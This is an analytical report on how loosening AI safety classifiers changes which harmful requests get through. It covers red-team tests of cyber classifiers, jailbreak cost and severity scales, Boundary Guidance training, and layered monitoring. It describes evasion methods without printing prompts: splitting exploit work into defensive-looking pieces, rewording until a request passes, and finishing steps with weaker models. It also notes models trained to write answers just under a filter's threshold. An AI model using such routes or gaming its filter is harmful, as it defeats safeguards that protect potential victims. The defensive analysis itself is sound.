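Anthropic's tests on finding vulnerabilities used real requests that its monitoring probes had picked out. This makes the tests more realistic, but they leave out any request the probes missed, which is a form of verification bias.

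Anthropic also tested the classifiers with an automated attacker that could call the protected model 400 times per task, and could go back and try again whenever it was blocked. The tasks included encrypting a victim's files for ransom and stealing data. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, which is evidence against a large overall rise in misses under attack. But the two models could still fail on different tasks.

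Gray Swan, an outside security company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With a sample of 100, the true success rate for similar harmful questions could still be about 3%.

Trajectory Labs, another testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers split the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as a fix for a vulnerability and a test to check it. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. When the testers stated their real aim, the classifiers blocked them.

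These ten cases are the best published clue to where harmful requests still get past the cyber classifiers. All ten relied on requests that looked harmless one at a time, as did the hackers in OpenAI's report who asked for innocuous pieces of code. Fable 5's larger safety margin also caught ordinary debugging, so it may have blocked some such requests by accident. Anthropic could check this by running the same ten conversations through the old classifiers.

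### What outsiders can conclude about concentration

| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Share of removals that are correct | Percentage fall in fallbacks or interventions |
| Misses | Share of views that break the current rules | Results on cyber test sets, no miss rate for biology |
| Kinds of harm | Separate figures for each policy category | Combined cyber coverage, with separate tests for source code and compiled programs |
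| Severity | No ranking within a category | Four tiers, with no separate miss rates |
| Attempts to evade the filter | Not part of the prevalence figures | Automated and human attacks on the cyber classifiers |

After Meta loosened its filters, people saw more violent and graphic content on Facebook, and Meta accepts that its changes were partly responsible. Prevalence in most other categories hardly moved at first, so the new misses look concentrated in certain categories. It is less clear whether they were also concentrated on particular people, countries or kinds of wording, because prevalence averages over all of these. The prevalence of hateful conduct before and after cannot be directly compared, because Meta also changed its rules on what counts.

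Outsiders know less about Anthropic's misses than about Meta's, but more about which requests Anthropic intended to allow. In cybersecurity, the change allowed one known kind of request, and the tests suggest that the remaining weakness is in tasks split into harmless-looking parts. In biology, the 85% figure would be the same whether the new misses were concentrated, diffuse or almost absent.

Anthropic could settle much of this without revealing how to evade its classifiers. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. It could have run the launch and August classifiers on the same stored requests and published an estimate of how many harmful requests in each broad category only the August classifiers missed. This comparison is harder now because eligible business customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic storing their data, so the sample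 would exclude any misses in their traffic.

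## When users and models adapt to the filter

People who want harmful answers can look for requests that a filter passes, and developers can train a model to write answers that its filter passes. Counting newly missed cases in stored traffic doesn't measure either kind of adaptation. Misses that look spread out in that count can therefore become concentrated once people learn which requests work.

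### Average risk and the risk from someone who can choose

If people keep sending the same mix of harmful requests, residual risk is a sum over all kinds of request:

residual risk = number of harmful requests × sum of (share × miss rate × harm per miss)

A kind with a tiny share adds little to this sum, however often the classifier misses it. But shares don't matter to someone who can choose which kind to send. The most harm that person can expect to do with one attempt is

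largest value of (miss rate × harm per miss) among the kinds within reach

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 harmful requests of ten kinds, nine common and one rare, and its owner loosens the classifier.

| | Each of nine common kinds | The rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,110 | 10 |
| Harm per miss | 1 | 2 |
| Miss rate, before and after | 5% to 5.2% | 5% to 50% |
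| Residual risk, before and after | 55.5 to 57.7 | 1 to 10 |
| Expected harm per attempt, before and after | 0.05 to 0.052 | 0.1 to 1 |

If traffic doesn't change, total residual risk rises 6%, from about 500 to 529. An owner who labelled every request would find about 20 new misses across the common kinds and four or five of the rare kind. But the expected harm from each attempt by someone who can send the rare kind rises tenfold.

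Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests switch from the common kinds to the rare one. With the classifier unchanged, residual risk nearly doubles, to about 1,003, and the rare kind's share of all misses rises from 1% to 34%.

Some users can't switch to another kind of harm. Someone who wants ransomware gains nothing from an answer about poisons, but can easily reword the request. The owner should therefore look for the largest product among kinds of wording as well as kinds of harm.

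Equal miss rates don't solve the problem either. A classifier gives the same request nearly the same score every time, so a 5% miss rate means that about 5% of harmful requests pass, not that each one has a 5% chance of passing on every attempt. Someone who finds a request that passes can send it again or share it.

Jailbreak tests give some idea of how much this matters. MLCommons, an industry consortium, compared 39 models' ordinary safety ratings with their scores under jailbreak attack, and every model did worse under attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it gives 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2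 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because similar attempts tend to fail together, but a person who learns from each failure may do better than these figures suggest.

### What it costs to find a gap

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a class of harmful requests. In July 2026, it tested four models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters after the test, so the results can't show whether the change made a jailbreak cheaper to find. Repeating the test on each new version of the filters could show this.

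The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains why dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found is misleading. An attacker may need only one, and many of those found may be minor variants of each other. Suppose testers spend $10,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. If the 100 are unrelated, an attacker might find a first one for about $100. If they are all variants of one the testers found near the end, the first one cost them almost $10,000.

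Scattered gaps are therefore not always safer than concentrated ones. Someone searching blindly is more likely to find one of many scattered gaps than a single large one, though the large gap is easier to reuse once found.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, whereas a universal one lets the user pick the most harmful kind of request. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time, and an answer does between 1 and 1,000 units of harm depending on the kind of request. The expected harm per attempt is 0.5 units if the jailbreak works only for the mildest kind, and up to 500 if it works for every kind.

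How broadly a jailbreak works also matters when causing harm takes several steps. An attacker whose jailbreak helps with only one of eight steps still needs another way to do the other seven.

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026) says it suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant. Anthropic aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. This aim is reasonable if narrow jailbreaks give attackers little, but a narrow jailbreak that unlocks a single very dangerous task can be worse than a broad one that unlocks many mildly harmful tasks.

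### Grading a gap by what it yields

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could lead to real attacks.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
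| Breadth | How many tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if one output is dangerous enough by itself or the company can't fix the gap soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

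The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would be rated level 0.

The scale is meant for jailbreaks, but an owner could also use it to grade the cases a looser classifier newly misses. If the classifier now passes a plainly worded harmful request, anyone can find the gap and use it at once, so it would score high on the last two axes. Its severity would depend mainly on capability gain and breadth. The scale doesn't account for how often people send such requests, so it is better suited to measuring the risk from someone who can choose which requests to send than the average risk.

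Companies and outside testers may still disagree about the scores. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and don't guarantee action. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would make it easier to see exactly where companies and testers disagree, but someone independent would still have to check the scores.

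### When the protected model adapts

Developers often train a model to write answers that its filter is less likely to block. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that this tends to produce answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Small scoring errors there cause more false alarms and more misses.

The argument starts from the value to the system's owner of blocking or showing an answer. Let t be the answer's score, with higher scores for answers that look more harmful. As t rises, the value of blocking the answer never falls and the value of showing it never rises. The best threshold is the score at which the two values are equal. Since the owner gets the larger of the two values at every score, the system's value is lowest at the threshold.

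Ball and Haupt therefore propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards a model during training for answers far from the threshold on either side. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward is

reward = usefulness of the answer + |t − 0.5|

A harmless answer gets a higher reward if it is clearly harmless, and a harmful answer gets a higher reward at a score of 0.95 than at 0.55 because the filter is more likely to stop it.

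Four models were trained on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged what users would see, and a blocked answer counted as harmless but unhelpful.

| Model | Harm score, before and after | Helpfulness score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 to 0.17 | 2.13 to 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 to 0.04 | 2.72 to 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 to 0.04 | 2.63 to 2.66 |
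| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 to 0.03 | 2.77 to 2.71 |

Harm fell in all four models, and the one drop in helpfulness was small enough to be due to chance. But these results compare Boundary Guidance with the original models, not with models trained to avoid the filter. They show that the method can help, but they don't measure how strongly ordinary training pushes answers towards the threshold.

The method also needs a good filter. When Ball and Haupt rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for distance from the threshold and used a smaller filter, ShieldGemma-2B, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. If a filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, the training could make a model produce more of it. The choice of 0.5 as the threshold matters too. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01, yet the reward treats a calibrated score of 0.2 as fairly safe.

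Ball and Haupt's argument suggests that loosening a filter could add more risk than is first apparent, though they did not test changing the filter after training. Suppose ordinary training has left many harmful answers with scores just below 0.5. These already pass, so raising the threshold to 0.7 may release few others at first and seem to add little risk. If developers then train the model against the new threshold, the scores of its harmful answers can rise towards 0.7. The owner would have to repeat the test after that training to find the additional harmful answers that the filter misses.

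A model trained with Boundary Guidance should have few answers scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, so a modest rise in the threshold should let few more through. Retraining the filter or dropping a rule is riskier, because the model may now rely on the filter to stop openly harmful answers. For example, one of Ball and Haupt's variants rewarded models for giving clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the assumption that the filter would catch them. The filter missed some, and the harm score rose in three of the four models, from 0.14 to 0.27 in the largest.

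### Account monitoring, later layers and weaker models

People who search for gaps in a filter may get caught, because each failed attempt can raise a flag and enough flags can lead to a ban. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Loosening a filter weakens account monitoring because it also removes flags. Suppose the owner in the ten-kind example bans an account after five flags, and each attempt passes or fails independently. Loosening the filter then cuts the chance that someone sending the rare kind is banned before getting an answer from 77% to 3%. Monitoring also fails if a person learns a working request from someone else or needs only one answer. It works best against long projects, where the owner can still close the account before the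 user has everything.

Later safeguards may stop what the first classifier passes. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same requests. Karne found that the main model and its monitors often miss the same indirectly worded requests. Someone who can choose how to word a request will favour wording that gets past both.

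In a two-stage system, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one escalates, so raising the first threshold removes both checks from the exchanges that are no longer escalated. A review of stored conversations can catch these exchanges, but only after the user has the answer.

Finally, a gap in the filter may give users only what weaker models already offer. In the Amazon case, Anthropic said users could get the same output from Opus 4.8 and from other companies' models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. The FAR.AI results strengthen this argument, because someone blocked by Fable 5 can use a model that is cheaper to jailbreak. A miss then adds only the harm made possible by the extra help Fable 5 gives over the other model.

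A weaker model might explain one step of an attack while a stronger one completes the whole attack, so the owner has to compare the models on the full task. The comparison goes out of date when the stronger model improves or other companies tighten their safeguards. If every company loosens its filters because harmful help is available elsewhere, each one makes the others' argument for loosening seem stronger, and the total amount of harmful help available grows.
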